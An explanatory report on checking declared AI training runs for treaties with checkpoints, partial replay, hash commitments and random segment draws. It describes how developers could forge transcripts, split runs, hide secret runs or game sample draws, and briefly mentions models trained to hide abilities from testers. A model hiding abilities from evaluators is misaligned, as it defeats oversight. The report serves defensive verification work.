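# Checking a declared AI training run with saved checkpoints and partial replay

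## What replaying part of a training run can show

Partial replay is a proposed method for checking how an AI developer trained a model. The developer saves copies of the model during training, together with the code and data. An inspector recomputes some stretches of the run from these copies and checks whether the results agree with the developer's records. Most researchers have in mind an international agreement on AI, under which one government may want assurance that another country's model was trained with less than an agreed amount of computing, or without certain kinds of data. The idea comes from academic work on computer security, and the early experiments used models much smaller than those a treaty would cover.

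### The parts of a training run

A language model is a program that predicts text, and its behaviour depends on its weights: the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them or more, that training adjusts. Training starts from random weights and goes in steps. At each step the computer takes a batch, which is a group of examples from the training data, runs the model on it and measures the loss, a number for how far the model's predictions fell from the right answers. It then works out the gradient, meaning how the loss would change if each weight went up slightly. A gradient step moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

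new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights. Large runs usually add an optimizer, a rule that uses gradients and some memory of earlier steps to decide each move. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps running averages of past gradients for every weight, and these averages are its state. Two runs with identical weights but different optimizer states will take different next steps, so repeating a step requires both the weights and the optimizer state.

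Training also uses randomness to set the starting weights and the order of the data. This randomness is repeatable because it comes from a pseudorandom generator started with a short number called a random seed. The same seed always gives the same stream of random-looking numbers.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and the optimizer's state at one moment, and a segment is the stretch of training between two successive checkpoints. The training transcript consists of the code and settings, the data in order, and the checkpoints. A cryptographic hash is a short string that a standard formula produces from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore give an inspector the hash today and the file a year later, and the inspector can tell whether the file has changed.

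A run that trains 1 trillion weights (also called parameters) on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) would take about 9 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, based on the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token.

### Why the inspector replays only a sample

A training run is almost deterministic given the starting weights, the optimizer's state, the data in order, the seed and the code. The obvious check is to repeat the whole run and see whether it produces the same model.

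Checking a run by repeating all of it takes as much computing as the original. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, puts the speed of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre AI chip, at 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, the example run takes a little over a million chip-days, or 10,000 chips for about 104 days, and a re-run would take the same. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government checking every run this way would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. A full re-run would also be inconclusive, because tiny differences in how hardware does arithmetic add up, and two honest runs of the same transcript end at slightly different weights.

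Replaying separate segments eases both problems. Each replay starts from a recorded checkpoint, so the drift can build up over only one segment. The inspector can also choose how much computing to use. Replaying 1 per cent of the example run takes about 10,000 chip-days, or 1,000 chips for ten days.

Sampling can miss small lies about the training data. Choi and colleagues concede that any check that uses little compute will almost certainly miss a false transcript that differs from the true one in only a few pieces of data, so they aim to catch lies about a substantial fraction of the data.

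Replay also raises a secrecy problem, because whoever replays a segment needs the complete starting checkpoint, and a checkpoint from late in a run is nearly the finished model. A developer or its government may regard these files as among the most valuable things it owns. Choi and colleagues assume that the inspector may see everything and will keep it safe. Shavit instead assumes a rival who isn't allowed to see any of it, and proposes running the replay on a trusted cluster, a small isolated set of chips that both sides have vetted.

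### Faithfulness and uniqueness

A replay can match the recorded result exactly without showing where the weights came from. Suppose a developer has trained a model on forbidden data and wants it to pass inspection. It could submit a transcript that lists the finished weights as the random starting weights and contains no training steps. The inspector's replay would match because the starting and final checkpoints are identical.

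Choi and colleagues use this case to separate two properties that a sound transcript must have. Faithfulness means that running the declared transcript gives the declared results. The no-step run is trivially faithful. Uniqueness means that nobody could feasibly produce a passing transcript without having done the declared run. In their version, the developer must be unable to find, even with a great deal of time, a second dataset such that training on it would actually produce the same final weights. The no-step run fails this requirement because the same trick works for any model.

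The opposite failure can occur when an agreement fixes the seed and data order in advance, so that the declared run could produce only one set of weights, but the inspector computes nothing. The developer can then still invent a series of checkpoints that ends at the forbidden model. Replay would reveal this, because training from an invented checkpoint on the declared data would not produce the next one.

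So replay tests only faithfulness. Uniqueness has to come from constraints on what counts as an acceptable run, most of which are set before the run begins. For example, Shavit points out that a developer could report one long run as many short ones, each "starting" where the last one stopped, so that no single run looks large. He suggests requiring every run to draw its starting weights from a known pseudorandom generator and a short seed, which an inspector can check quickly. Forged transcripts that combine plausible starting weights with doctored data need stronger remedies.

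Choi and colleagues want an honest transcript to pass with probability at least 1 − δ₁ and a forged one to fail with probability at least 1 − δ₂, where both δs are far below one half. In a treaty setting, δ₁ is the chance of accusing a state that reported honestly, and δ₂ is the chance of clearing a state that did not. They do not prove that their own tools meet this standard, but present them as heuristics that withstood the attacks known at the time.

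### From ownership disputes to treaties

The idea began with a much milder adversary. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, had two situations in mind. In one, somebody steals or copies a model, and a court has to decide which of two parties trained it. In the other, a company farms out training to outside workers and wants to know that they did the work. The scheme, proof-of-learning, has the trainer log checkpoints and the order of the batches, and a verifier recomputes a selection of the steps between them. A thief has the finished weights and perhaps the dataset, but not the log, and would have to reconstruct a path backwards from the end. Jia and colleagues argued that going backwards takes at least as much computing as training forwards. That was enough for their purpose, because they counted as dishonest forgery only strategies cheaper than the original training.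 (Later researchers did find ways to forge the logs of the original scheme.)

Shavit applied the method to treaties, where this reasoning is much less reassuring. A state that breaks an agreement ran the real training itself, so it has the true transcript and can build a false one from it. It may also be willing to spend twice as much on a forbidden model if nobody notices. Shavit therefore judges a scheme by how much computing the inspector needs to check a transcript and how much a cheat needs to forge one. The aim is to make forgery require so much computing that evasion is impractical. His version of the problem covers the training settings as well as the data, and it starts from snapshots of the weights that the chips themselves log during training.

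The paper by Choi and colleagues came later the same year and narrows the question to the training data. Its formal requirement is stricter, since the check should hold against any computationally feasible forgery, even one that takes more compute than the original run. A scheme that met this standard would also serve as proof-of-learning.

| | Jia and colleagues | Shavit | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
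| Setting | Ownership disputes, outsourced training | Domestic rules and treaties | Audits by regulators, customers or other states |
| What the trainer must prove | That it did the computing behind the final weights, and did it correctly | That the reported data and settings are the original ones behind a logged snapshot | That the reported data, in order, produced the final weights |
| What a cheat already holds | Final weights, dataset and settings, but not the random choices | The whole true transcript | The whole true transcript |
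| What a cheat may spend | Less than the original training | More than the original training | Anything computationally feasible |
| What the inspector sees | The log, as a trusted party | Hashes, and a verdict from a trusted cluster | The whole transcript, as a trusted party |

A result showing that proof-of-learning resists a thief on a limited budget is weak evidence that it would resist a state. Shavit makes the same point, writing that there might be "a long way to go" because the schemes of the time were heuristic even against the thief.

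### Which treaty rules a confirmed transcript could support

Replay is never the point in itself. Once the inspector believes the transcript, the inspector (or a program that both sides have approved) can read off whether the run kept to the rules. Shavit lists the kinds of facts a transcript would reveal:

- The total computing that went into training. It follows from the size and design of the model and the amount of data. The example run, at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, would pass under a ceiling of 10²⁶ with a tenth to spare.
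- The kind of data, for instance whether the text includes code for breaking into computer systems.
- The settings, such as the share of steps that used reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model tries things and a score rewards the better attempts.
- The finished model's scores on agreed tests, including tests after some further training on a particular task.

Rules can also combine these. One of Shavit's examples would bar a model with more than a set amount of reinforcement learning for writing code from scoring above a set level on a benchmark. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by the research institute RAND, adds rules that halt further development of a model, require public disclosure of training compute, or limit models for military purposes.

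Replay is close to essential for checking the computing, data and settings on this list, because the finished weights do not plainly show any of them. It matters less for test scores, because an inspector with access to the model could run the tests without replaying anything. The transcript still helps there by recording what went into the training. A developer may have trained a model to hide an ability from testers, and an inspector who knows how it was trained can choose better tests.

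Partial replay is poorly suited to checking rules that allow no exceptions. Baker and colleagues treat a rule about 90 per cent of the training data as checkable in principle, but do not promise the same for a rule about 100 per cent, since a small amount of computing would be enough to break it. For example, a sample of segments could miss a violation of a total ban on certain biological sequences. Confirming that a model stayed under a computing ceiling also does not show that the ceiling was set at the right level. Shavit notes that nobody can yet reliably predict what a model will be able to do from the amount of computing used to train it.

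### Runs that nobody declared

Replay can check only the runs a developer has declared. A company could hand over flawless transcripts for three models and train a fourth in another building, and replaying the three would not reveal the fourth.

Baker and colleagues build their framework around this division. Inspectors must check that declared uses of AI chips are described accurately and follow the rules, and replay helps with checking accuracy. They must also establish that there are no undeclared uses, whether in data centres they know about or in hidden ones. A developer who wants to cheat will exploit whichever check is weakest, so a system with excellent replay but poor detection of secret data centres is still a poor system.

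Replay can help indirectly with data centres that inspectors know about, through a method called compute accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how it works. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors confirm the entries partly by re-running some of them, and the operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. Suppose a site with 10,000 H100s ran for 150 days, which makes 1.5 million chip-days. At full speed, the example run explains about 1.04 million of them. The remaining 460,000 or so would be enough for a secret run of 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Real chips fall short of full speed, so the operator will attribute the gap to inefficiency, which may be true. The inspector then needs an independent estimate of how efficient the run should have been, which Baker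 and colleagues list among the unsolved research problems.

Shavit's scheme addresses the same gap in a different way, by having chips log snapshots. Every snapshot an inspector finds must have a transcript that explains it, and a secret run leaves snapshots without one. This check still requires inspectors to know which chips exist and who has them. For hidden sites, the proposals rely instead on tracking chips through the supply chain, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work.

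### Who proposes replay, and where policy stands

Replay now appears in several of the main plans for verifying AI agreements, generally as one part among many. The RAND-led paper includes it in a layer of checks outside the chips, alongside power meters, and treats detecting data and code built to fool a partial re-run as an open problem. Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, call the trusted computing infrastructure that replay requires "a tall order" and say most of the mechanisms they review are years away from use. MIRI's *Summary* of that work, from March 2026, still lists re-running a fraction of logged activity on mutually trusted hardware as an option. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack,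 Trager and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have verified, where a replay could run. They judged that rules on data-centre computing could not be verified at the time but could be after five years of serious effort.

These endorsements are not fully independent, because the RAND-led and Oxford reports share an author, as do the Oxford and MIRI reports, and the RAND-led and MIRI reports both draw on Shavit. Experts outside this group disagree widely. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* found that experts' estimates for hardware-based verification between states ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

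No agreement or pilot that adopts replay had come to public notice by early December 2026. After the summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue in November, as Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. The dialogue, on "superintelligence", was to cover sharing testing methods and a direct line for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Later that month, the two governments reached an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, which the US Treasury secretary announced, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).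 None of these announced steps provides for replay. The closest thing to a precedent is a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests with the developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, but the pilot tested a model and did not replay its training.

Technical work continues at a modest scale. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May, with recomputation among the topics. On 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of American, Chinese and other authors, set out approaches the two countries might explore together in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They cautioned that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing.

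People also disagree about what to build first. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, sees growing interest in checking only inference, the everyday running of finished models, which would be enough to police a complete pause on training. Sampled recomputation might also be used to check inference. Lui argues that checking training is harder but would let some training continue under agreed limits. Without either kind of check, enforcement would be cruder. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stay off.

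## What the developer must record and keep

To replay a stretch of training, an inspector needs everything that affected its result. Most of this takes up little space, but checkpoints are large because each one holds several numbers for every weight in the model. They account for nearly all of the storage and most of the risk of theft.

### The contents of a transcript

Two recent projects show what a complete record involves. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model of the same name, with 1.6 billion weights, which the company Gensyn trained so that outsiders could repeat any step. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, built a similar record for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data), but their runs lasted only a few hundred steps.

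The transcript must first include the code that defines the model's design and optimizer, feeds in data and combines results from many chips. The inspector can't replay any of the training without it, and even a slightly different version may produce the wrong weights, which is easy to mistake for cheating. Engineers often change code during long runs, so the transcript needs every version and the step at which each came into use.

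Settings also change during a run. OPEN-1B's learning rate rose over the first 667 steps and then fell gradually to a tenth of its peak, while the batch size tripled in two jumps, from 3.1 million tokens to 9.4 million. An inspector who starts from a mid-run checkpoint has to know how far along these schedules the run was, or the replay will take steps of the wrong size.

A replay diverges immediately unless it draws the same random numbers as the original run. Recording the random seed, a single number (42 for OPEN-1B), isn't enough to ensure this. Donaghy and colleagues point out that an ordinary processor, an Nvidia chip and an Apple chip turn the same seed into three different streams of numbers. On an Nvidia chip, the stream also depends on how the program splits up the work. The transcript must therefore identify the generator as well as the seed, and a checkpoint must normally include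 the generator's current position.

The software versions and the type and number of chips matter because they affect the order in which numbers are added. Computers round the result of nearly every operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total. If the transcript leaves these details out, an honest run may still replay to roughly the right weights, but the inspector will have to tolerate a larger gap. Xia and colleagues avoid the problem by replaying only on the same type of chip with the same software.

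The developer must also keep the training data itself, because web pages change and a list of their addresses isn't enough to recover the original text. The order of the data matters as much as its content, because a different batch gives a different gradient. With ordinary data-loading software, the order depends on the number of chips, which makes it hard to recover. OPEN-1B instead uses the seed to define one fixed sequence of text blocks, which is divided among the chips. Its saved state includes the number of documents used so far from each source and any leftover text waiting to go into the next block. If a model generates some of its own training data during the run, the developer must save that too.

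Finally, Shavit requires checkpoints to include the optimizer's state as well as the weights, as do Xia and colleagues. Many large runs calculate with 16-bit weights but keep a more precise 32-bit master copy, because a single step often changes a weight by too little for 16 bits to express. If the checkpoint omits the master copy, the replay starts from rounded weights.

The developer doesn't need to save everything the chips computed. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a proposal for auditing fine-tuning, rejects storing the intermediate results from every layer of the model at every step, because the volume of data soon becomes impractical. An inspector can recompute most of these results from a few stored ones.

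Choi and colleagues note that developers already save checkpoints routinely during large runs. Beyond that, their method only requires the developer to fix the data order and the starting seeds, and to store the seeds used in training. The seeds are easy to store, but keeping the checkpoints is more of a burden. A developer who saves checkpoints to recover from crashes needs only the latest one or two and can overwrite the rest, whereas an inspector may ask for any of them months later.

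### The storage bill for a large run

The example run trains a model with 1 trillion weights on 10,000 chips for about 104 days. Each weight needs 14 bytes in a checkpoint: 2 for the 16-bit version, 4 for the master copy and 8 for Adam's two 32-bit averages. A checkpoint is therefore 14 terabytes (TB). A 28 TB hard drive, which holds two checkpoints, cost around 500 euros in early 2026, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026).

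| Checkpoints kept | Time between them | Total size | Drives | Cost of drives | Average writing speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5 hours | 14,000 TB | 500 | €250,000 | 1.6 GB a second |
| 10,000 | 15 minutes | 140,000 TB | 5,000 | €2.5 million | 16 GB a second |
| 100,000 | 90 seconds | 1.4 million TB | 50,000 | €25 million | 156 GB a second |

By comparison, the training data is small. At 4 bytes a token, 15 trillion tokens take up 60 TB, a little more than four checkpoints do.

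Baker and colleagues assume that an H100 costs $2 an hour, which would make the example run's computing cost about $50 million. Storing a thousand checkpoints would add roughly 0.5 per cent to that, and storing a hundred thousand would add about 50 per cent. Shavit expects developers to accept an overhead of 1 per cent much more readily than one of 20 per cent, so a thousand checkpoints looks affordable, but a hundred thousand doesn't unless the developer can reuse the drives for many runs. These figures cover only bare drives and a single copy of each file, so servers, electricity and backups would add to them. Saving more checkpoints makes each replay shorter.

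Saving also takes time, and Shavit lists the pauses among the overheads of his scheme. If training stops for every save and the storage system writes 100 gigabytes a second, each checkpoint takes 140 seconds to save, and a thousand of them delay the run by 39 hours, or 1.6 per cent. With a hundred thousand checkpoints, each save would be due before the previous one had finished.

Developers usually shorten this pause by copying the checkpoint quickly into ordinary memory, then writing it to disk while training continues. Xia and colleagues cut the pause from about 184 milliseconds to 5.5 this way. But their checkpoints covered only a small set of added weights, so the result is little evidence of how well the method would work at 14 TB.

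### Crashes, skipped batches and abandoned branches

Large runs are often interrupted. Cankaya and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3, in which a cluster of 16,384 chips had 419 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, the example run would have nearly 500 interruptions.

Interruptions affect how many checkpoints a developer would make even without inspections. If every interruption sent the run back to its last checkpoint and the checkpoints were 2.5 hours apart, repeated work would lengthen the run by about a quarter. Saving every half hour would reduce that to about 5 per cent. A developer would probably save that often for its own benefit, so keeping a thousand checkpoints for inspectors would mean keeping one in five of those it had already made.

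When a run crashes and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, it repeats some steps and leaves two records of them. OPEN-1B's training took seven segments because of such restarts. After each one, the team compared hashes on the repeated steps to confirm that the restarted run matched the original. This check works only if the arithmetic is exactly repeatable. In an ordinary run the two versions would differ slightly, so the developer must record in the transcript which one the run continued from.

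The developer must also record which batches it skipped. OPEN-1B's code skipped five updates whenever the gradient grew beyond a set size, which happened twice in 80,957 steps. An inspector who applied those ten updates would get different weights. Because the rule was part of the code, a replay can reproduce the skips. When an engineer decides by hand to skip some data, the only evidence is whatever the engineer wrote down. Allowing manual skips also gives a dishonest developer some control over what the model learns from, so an agreement might reasonably require automatic rules.

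Sometimes the loss jumps and doesn't recover. Engineers may then go back to an earlier checkpoint, change something and try again, which splits the transcript into one branch that leads to the finished model and another that stops. An inspector needs the records of the failed branch because it used chip time that would otherwise be unexplained, and because one of the snapshots that chips log under Shavit's scheme may come from that branch and match nothing else in the record. If developers could just say that a branch had failed and been deleted, they could explain away a secret run in the same way.

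OPEN-1B had a false start of this sort. In the original run, the gradient began to rise slowly at around 116 billion tokens because of a bug in the code, which the team then fixed. Under a treaty, the developer would need a separate transcript for that attempt. Shavit would also require one for every run on a chip that inspectors sample, including small experiments, because nobody can tell from a fragment of the weights whether it came from a large run or a small one.

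### Runs that start from another model

Developers often fine-tune one base model into several products, so their records form a tree. This complicates any rule about total computing. Suppose an agreement set a ceiling of 10²⁵ operations. The example run uses 9 × 10²⁵, but its developer could declare it as ten shorter runs of 9 × 10²⁴. Each would be under the ceiling and would replay correctly.

Shavit's rule that every run must start from seeded random weights would stop this. Applied strictly, it would also rule out fine-tuning, which has to start from trained weights. A more workable rule would let a run start from a declared seed or from a named checkpoint in another transcript, and would count the earlier run's computation toward the later run's total. The ten pieces would then add up to 9 × 10²⁵ operations again. A fine-tuned version of the example model that took another 10²⁴ operations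 would count as 9.1 × 10²⁵.

Such a rule depends on identifying the starting model reliably. Xia and colleagues include a hash of the base model in the description of the run and attach that description to the record of every step. When they removed this link in a test on a very small model, a developer could swap in a different base model undetected.

A developer may start from a published model that another company released years earlier without keeping a training transcript. Inspectors can't replay that earlier training without a transcript, so the agreement would need some default, such as an estimate of the computing used to train the published model.

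### How long to keep the record, and who holds it

Cankaya and colleagues assume that a data centre operator will store its records for as long as the agreement requires or the operator wants to be able to prove compliance. Under Shavit's proposal, developers keep their checkpoints until the inspector has checked them. There is a case for keeping them longer. Baker and colleagues suggest saving programs securely until better methods of analysis exist, which might deter a developer who could fool today's tests but not those available in five years.

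In Xia and colleagues' scheme, a developer that can't produce a requested file fails the audit. This rule is sensible, because a cheating developer could otherwise delete incriminating files and claim to have lost them. But some of 500 hard drives are bound to fail over several years, so an honest developer would need at least one spare copy of everything.

Each extra copy of the model increases the risk of theft. A thief who only wants to use the model needs the 16-bit weights from a late checkpoint, which take up 2 TB of its 14 TB. A single stolen drive could contain two complete checkpoints. With the master copy of the weights and the optimizer's state, the thief could also continue training from where the developer left off. To reduce the risk, the developer can keep the store disconnected from any network most of the time, because inspectors will need it only occasionally.

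Most proposals leave the files with the developer. Under Shavit's plan, the developer loads them onto the trusted cluster only when a replay is due. Scher and Thiergart propose a register of a data centre's activity, including checkpoints and settings, that stays encrypted except inside a facility that both sides trust.

Baker and colleagues list five ways to reduce the risks of storing sensitive data. They were thinking of training data and users' prompts, which might include medical records or classified intelligence, and not of checkpoints:

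- Exempt people and organisations that own only small amounts of the data, and accept their word about it.
- Let the owners of the data store it themselves and produce it on request.
- Keep it only briefly, perhaps for days, especially if no discrepancies turn up.
- Encrypt it in a physically secure data centre, keep it in the owner's own country, or both.
- Keep only a small random sample.

Encryption and local storage would work just as well for checkpoints. The exemption for small owners has no obvious equivalent in a run of this size, and the developer would already be storing its own data. If inspectors arrive months after training ends, checkpoints kept for only a few days would be gone before anyone could check them.

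Sampling is more promising, provided that it happens during the run. In *SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for checking the training of scientific models, the trainer commits to its record one epoch (one pass through the data) at a time. On tiny networks, this cut peak storage to between a fifth and a seventeenth of what keeping every checkpoint would need. Large language models may train on most of their data only once, so they would need blocks shorter than an epoch. In the example run, the developer could hash each block of checkpoints, let the inspector draw 1 per cent of the segments, and delete the checkpoints not needed to replay them. Ten segments out of a thousand need at most 20 checkpoints, which fit on ten drives instead of the 500 needed to keep every checkpoint.

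Baker and colleagues warn that sampling prompts while a system is running could let the operator change its behaviour in response to which prompts are chosen. This danger seems smaller for checkpoints if the hashes fix each block before segments are drawn from it. The bigger problem is that deletion is final. If a replay gave a doubtful result, or a whistleblower came forward a year later, the inspector would have no other segments to check.

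## Fixing the record with hashes before anyone inspects it

A developer that keeps the transcript on its own drives could rewrite it before the inspectors arrive. To rule this out, the developer hashes each file when it creates the file and sends the hash to the inspectors. The hash is a commitment, which the developer later opens by handing over the file so the inspectors can check it against the hash.

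### How a hash holds the developer to a file

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns any file into 256 bits (32 bytes), whether the file is a 14 TB checkpoint or a one-line settings file.

A cheating developer would want two versions of a checkpoint with the same hash, one genuine and one doctored, so that it could decide later which to show. Such a pair is called a collision. Finding one by trial and error takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts with a 256-bit hash, by the rule given in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018), a plan for nuclear inspections in North Korea. Cankaya and colleagues put the speed of a Bitcoin-mining chip at 2 × 10¹⁴ hashes a second, so a billion such chips would need more than 50 million years.

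A flaw in the hash function can make the search much shorter. Cryptographers had expected for years that SHA-1, an older function, would fail this way, and researchers eventually produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining two functions so that the result is safe if either one is. Each government could then choose a function it trusts.

Hashing takes little time compared with training. According to Cankaya and colleagues, a mid-range programmable chip can hash about 410 gigabits a second, so one chip would hash a 14 TB checkpoint in about four and a half minutes. The example run saves a thousand checkpoints, one every two and a half hours.

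### One root for many checkpoints

The developer could send the inspector a list of hashes, one for each file. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, replaces the list with a single hash called the root. Suppose a short run has eight checkpoints, C1 to C8. The developer hashes each file, then hashes the results together in pairs until only one is left:

| Level | What the developer hashes | Results |
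|---|---|---|
| Files | C1, C2, … C8 | h1, h2, … h8 |
| Pairs | h1 with h2, h3 with h4, h5 with h6, h7 with h8 | h12, h34, h56, h78 |
| Halves | h12 with h34, h56 with h78 | h1234, h5678 |
| Root | h1234 with h5678 | R |

At first, the inspector receives only R. Months later, the inspector asks to replay the segment from C5 to C6. The developer reveals those two files and two hashes, h78 and h1234, but not the other six checkpoints. The inspector hashes the files to get h5 and h6, hashes those together to get h56, hashes that with h78 to get h5678, and hashes that with h1234. If the result is R, these are the files the developer committed to. Changing one weight in C5 would change h5 and every hash computed from it, including R.

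The tree should also fix the order of the files. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for checking outsourced fine-tuning, hashes each checkpoint together with its position in the sequence, so the developer can't pass off the fifth checkpoint as the second.

The tree saves little for a thousand checkpoints, since a plain list of their hashes takes up only 32 kilobytes. It is far more useful for training data. If the developer cuts the example run's 15 trillion tokens into blocks of 8,192, a list of hashes for the roughly 1.8 billion blocks would take up 59 gigabytes. With a tree, the developer can open one block by sending the block and 31 hashes, which take up about a kilobyte.

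### Why guessable contents need a salt

Nobody can work backwards from a hash to the file, but it is possible to guess the file's contents, hash the guess and see whether it matches. This is easy for a file that lists a random seed of 42 and one of a dozen common learning rates, but hopeless for a checkpoint, because the weights could take far too many values.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much hashed text an inspector could recover by guessing. If each hash covered a single token from a vocabulary of 200,000, an inspector could hash the whole vocabulary in advance and identify every token. One cryptocurrency-mining chip could try all sequences of nearly four tokens in a month, or about seven if it tried only the 1,000 most likely tokens at each position. Blocks of 8,192 tokens are safe from this kind of search. But an inspector who has a copy of a book could split it into blocks the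 same way, hash them, and check whether the book is in the training data.

The remedy is a salt, a long random number that the developer adds to each file before hashing it and keeps secret until opening the file. A guesser would then have to guess the salt as well. This matters for the tree that Philippe and colleagues describe, which has a leaf for each of 151,200 points on a map of North Korea. All but one or two hundred leaves would record that nothing is there. Opening one leaf reveals the hash of its neighbour. Without a salt, all empty points with the same entry would have the same hash, which inspectors would recognise at once.

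Salts also hide some information an inspector might want. If two runs start from the same base model, its unsalted hashes match, so an inspector can see the link. Salted hashes differ, so the second transcript has to refer to the base model's entry in the first.

### What the inspector can learn from a hash

Before any segment is drawn, the inspector of the example run can hold a root that commits the developer to 14,000 TB of checkpoints without revealing anything about the weights. Arms-control specialists have long wanted something similar. As early as 1990, the American physicist Richard Garwin proposed using commitments to declare NATO and Soviet forces in Europe, according to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025). Under the North Korean plan, diplomats could arrive with one short number that committed them to a complete list of nuclear sites, then reveal the sites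 one at a time as talks progressed.

A commitment is not evidence that the record is true. A developer can hash an invented checkpoint as easily as a real one, just as a government can commit to a false list of warheads. Inspectors check the warhead list by visiting the site and counting, and they check the training record by replaying a segment of the run, which requires the files as well as their hashes.

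Inspectors usually need the checkpoints at both ends of a segment, so that they can replay it from the first and measure how far the resulting weights are from those in the second. If the arithmetic is exactly repeatable, as it was for OPEN-1B, they can open only the first checkpoint, replay the segment, and compare the hash of the result with the recorded hash. Otherwise this comparison doesn't work, because a rounding difference in a single weight gives a completely different hash.

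Opening files one at a time also protects a model less well than it protects a country's missile sites. Knowing one site tells an enemy little about the next, but the late checkpoints of a training run are all nearly the same model, so seeing one reveals most of what is in the others. An inspector who draws ten of the example run's thousand segments at random has about a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one from the last tenth of training.

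Hashes let the two sides postpone exposing the weights and choose where it happens. In Shavit's plan, the inspector gives the trusted cluster the hashes it received earlier, and the cluster checks the developer's files against them before it computes anything. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle avoid opening the files, but they would take much more computation.

### What has to happen first

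A hash shows that a file existed by the time the inspector received the hash, so the order in which hashes arrive matters a lot.

The developer should record hashes of the code, settings, seeds and ordered data before training starts. A developer who has already finished a forbidden run knows its final weights and can search for innocent-looking data that appears to lead to them. Shavit argues that committing to the data at the start prevents this, because the developer doesn't yet know which weights to aim for. Engineers change settings during a run, so a workable rule would also let the developer commit to a change before the step where it takes effect. Data that a model generates during its own training can't be fixed in advance, and Shavit doesn't offer a ready solution for that case.

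It is harder to show that the developer made this first commitment before training the model. Philippe and colleagues have the inspectors supply a random number that goes into the commitment, which shows that the commitment is no older than the number, but the training could still be older. To address this, Shavit has the chips log the commitment too, which shows that it came before any weights they record later.

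The developer commits to a hash of each checkpoint as training produces it. Anyone faking a lawful history for a forbidden run would then have to fake each checkpoint by the time its hash is due, without knowing how the real run will end.

The draw of segments to replay comes last, because a developer who knows which ones the inspector will replay can compute those honestly and fake the others. Su and colleagues derive the draw from a hash of the commitment to the final model, the commitment to the checkpoints, and a random value that becomes public only after the developer has posted both commitments. Without the random value, the developer could change the salt on a small file, recompute the root, see which segments the new root selects, and repeat until the selection missed every fake. If the developer had faked a tenth of the run and the inspector were going to replay ten segments, about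 one draw in three would miss every fake, so the search would take a fraction of a second. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, also mix a single-use random number into the draw, but their scheme issues challenges during training.

If two rival governments don't trust the same source of random numbers, they can generate a random number together with a coin-flip protocol, which Cankaya and colleagues use for a related purpose. Each side picks a random number and sends the other a hash of it. Once both hashes have arrived, the two sides reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they agree. Neither side can steer the result, because each committed to its number before seeing the other's. The side that reveals second could refuse if it dislikes the outcome, so an agreement would have to count a refusal as a failed inspection.

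### Two designs that put the steps together

*SciCheck* follows this order for small scientific models. The scientist can first experiment without recording anything. When a candidate is ready for checking, the scientist posts a blueprint to a ledger, a shared record that nobody can alter unnoticed. The blueprint fixes the dataset, the model's design, the settings and the procedure for that attempt. The ledger keeps rejected attempts as well as successful ones.

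At the end of each training epoch, the scientist puts that epoch's checkpoints into a Merkle tree and posts the root. The steps to replay are then drawn using randomness that didn't exist before the root was posted, such as the hash of the next block on a blockchain. The verifier checks the files for those steps against the root and replays the steps.

The tests covered three kinds of network with at most about 500,000 weights, two million times fewer than in the example run. In some runs the scientist had skipped part of the training and filled the gap by repeatedly committing the last genuine checkpoint. With ten segments replayed per run, the system rejected every run with 50 per cent of the training missing. It accepted 2 to 4 per cent of the runs with 30 per cent missing, and 31 to 47 per cent of those with 10 per cent missing. Chance explains most of these misses, since when 10 per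 cent of the segments are faked, ten randomly chosen segments will all be genuine about 35 per cent of the time.

One of the gaps the paper identifies in its design comes from revealing the draws an epoch at a time. If the verifier has promised to check ten segments and the tenth is drawn halfway through the run, the scientist knows that nobody will check the rest. The paper suggests giving every segment an independent chance of selection, so that past draws carry no information about future ones. In the example run, a 1 per cent chance for each of a thousand segments would usually mean between five and fifteen replays. Any scheme that saves storage by drawing and deleting during the run needs a rule like this.

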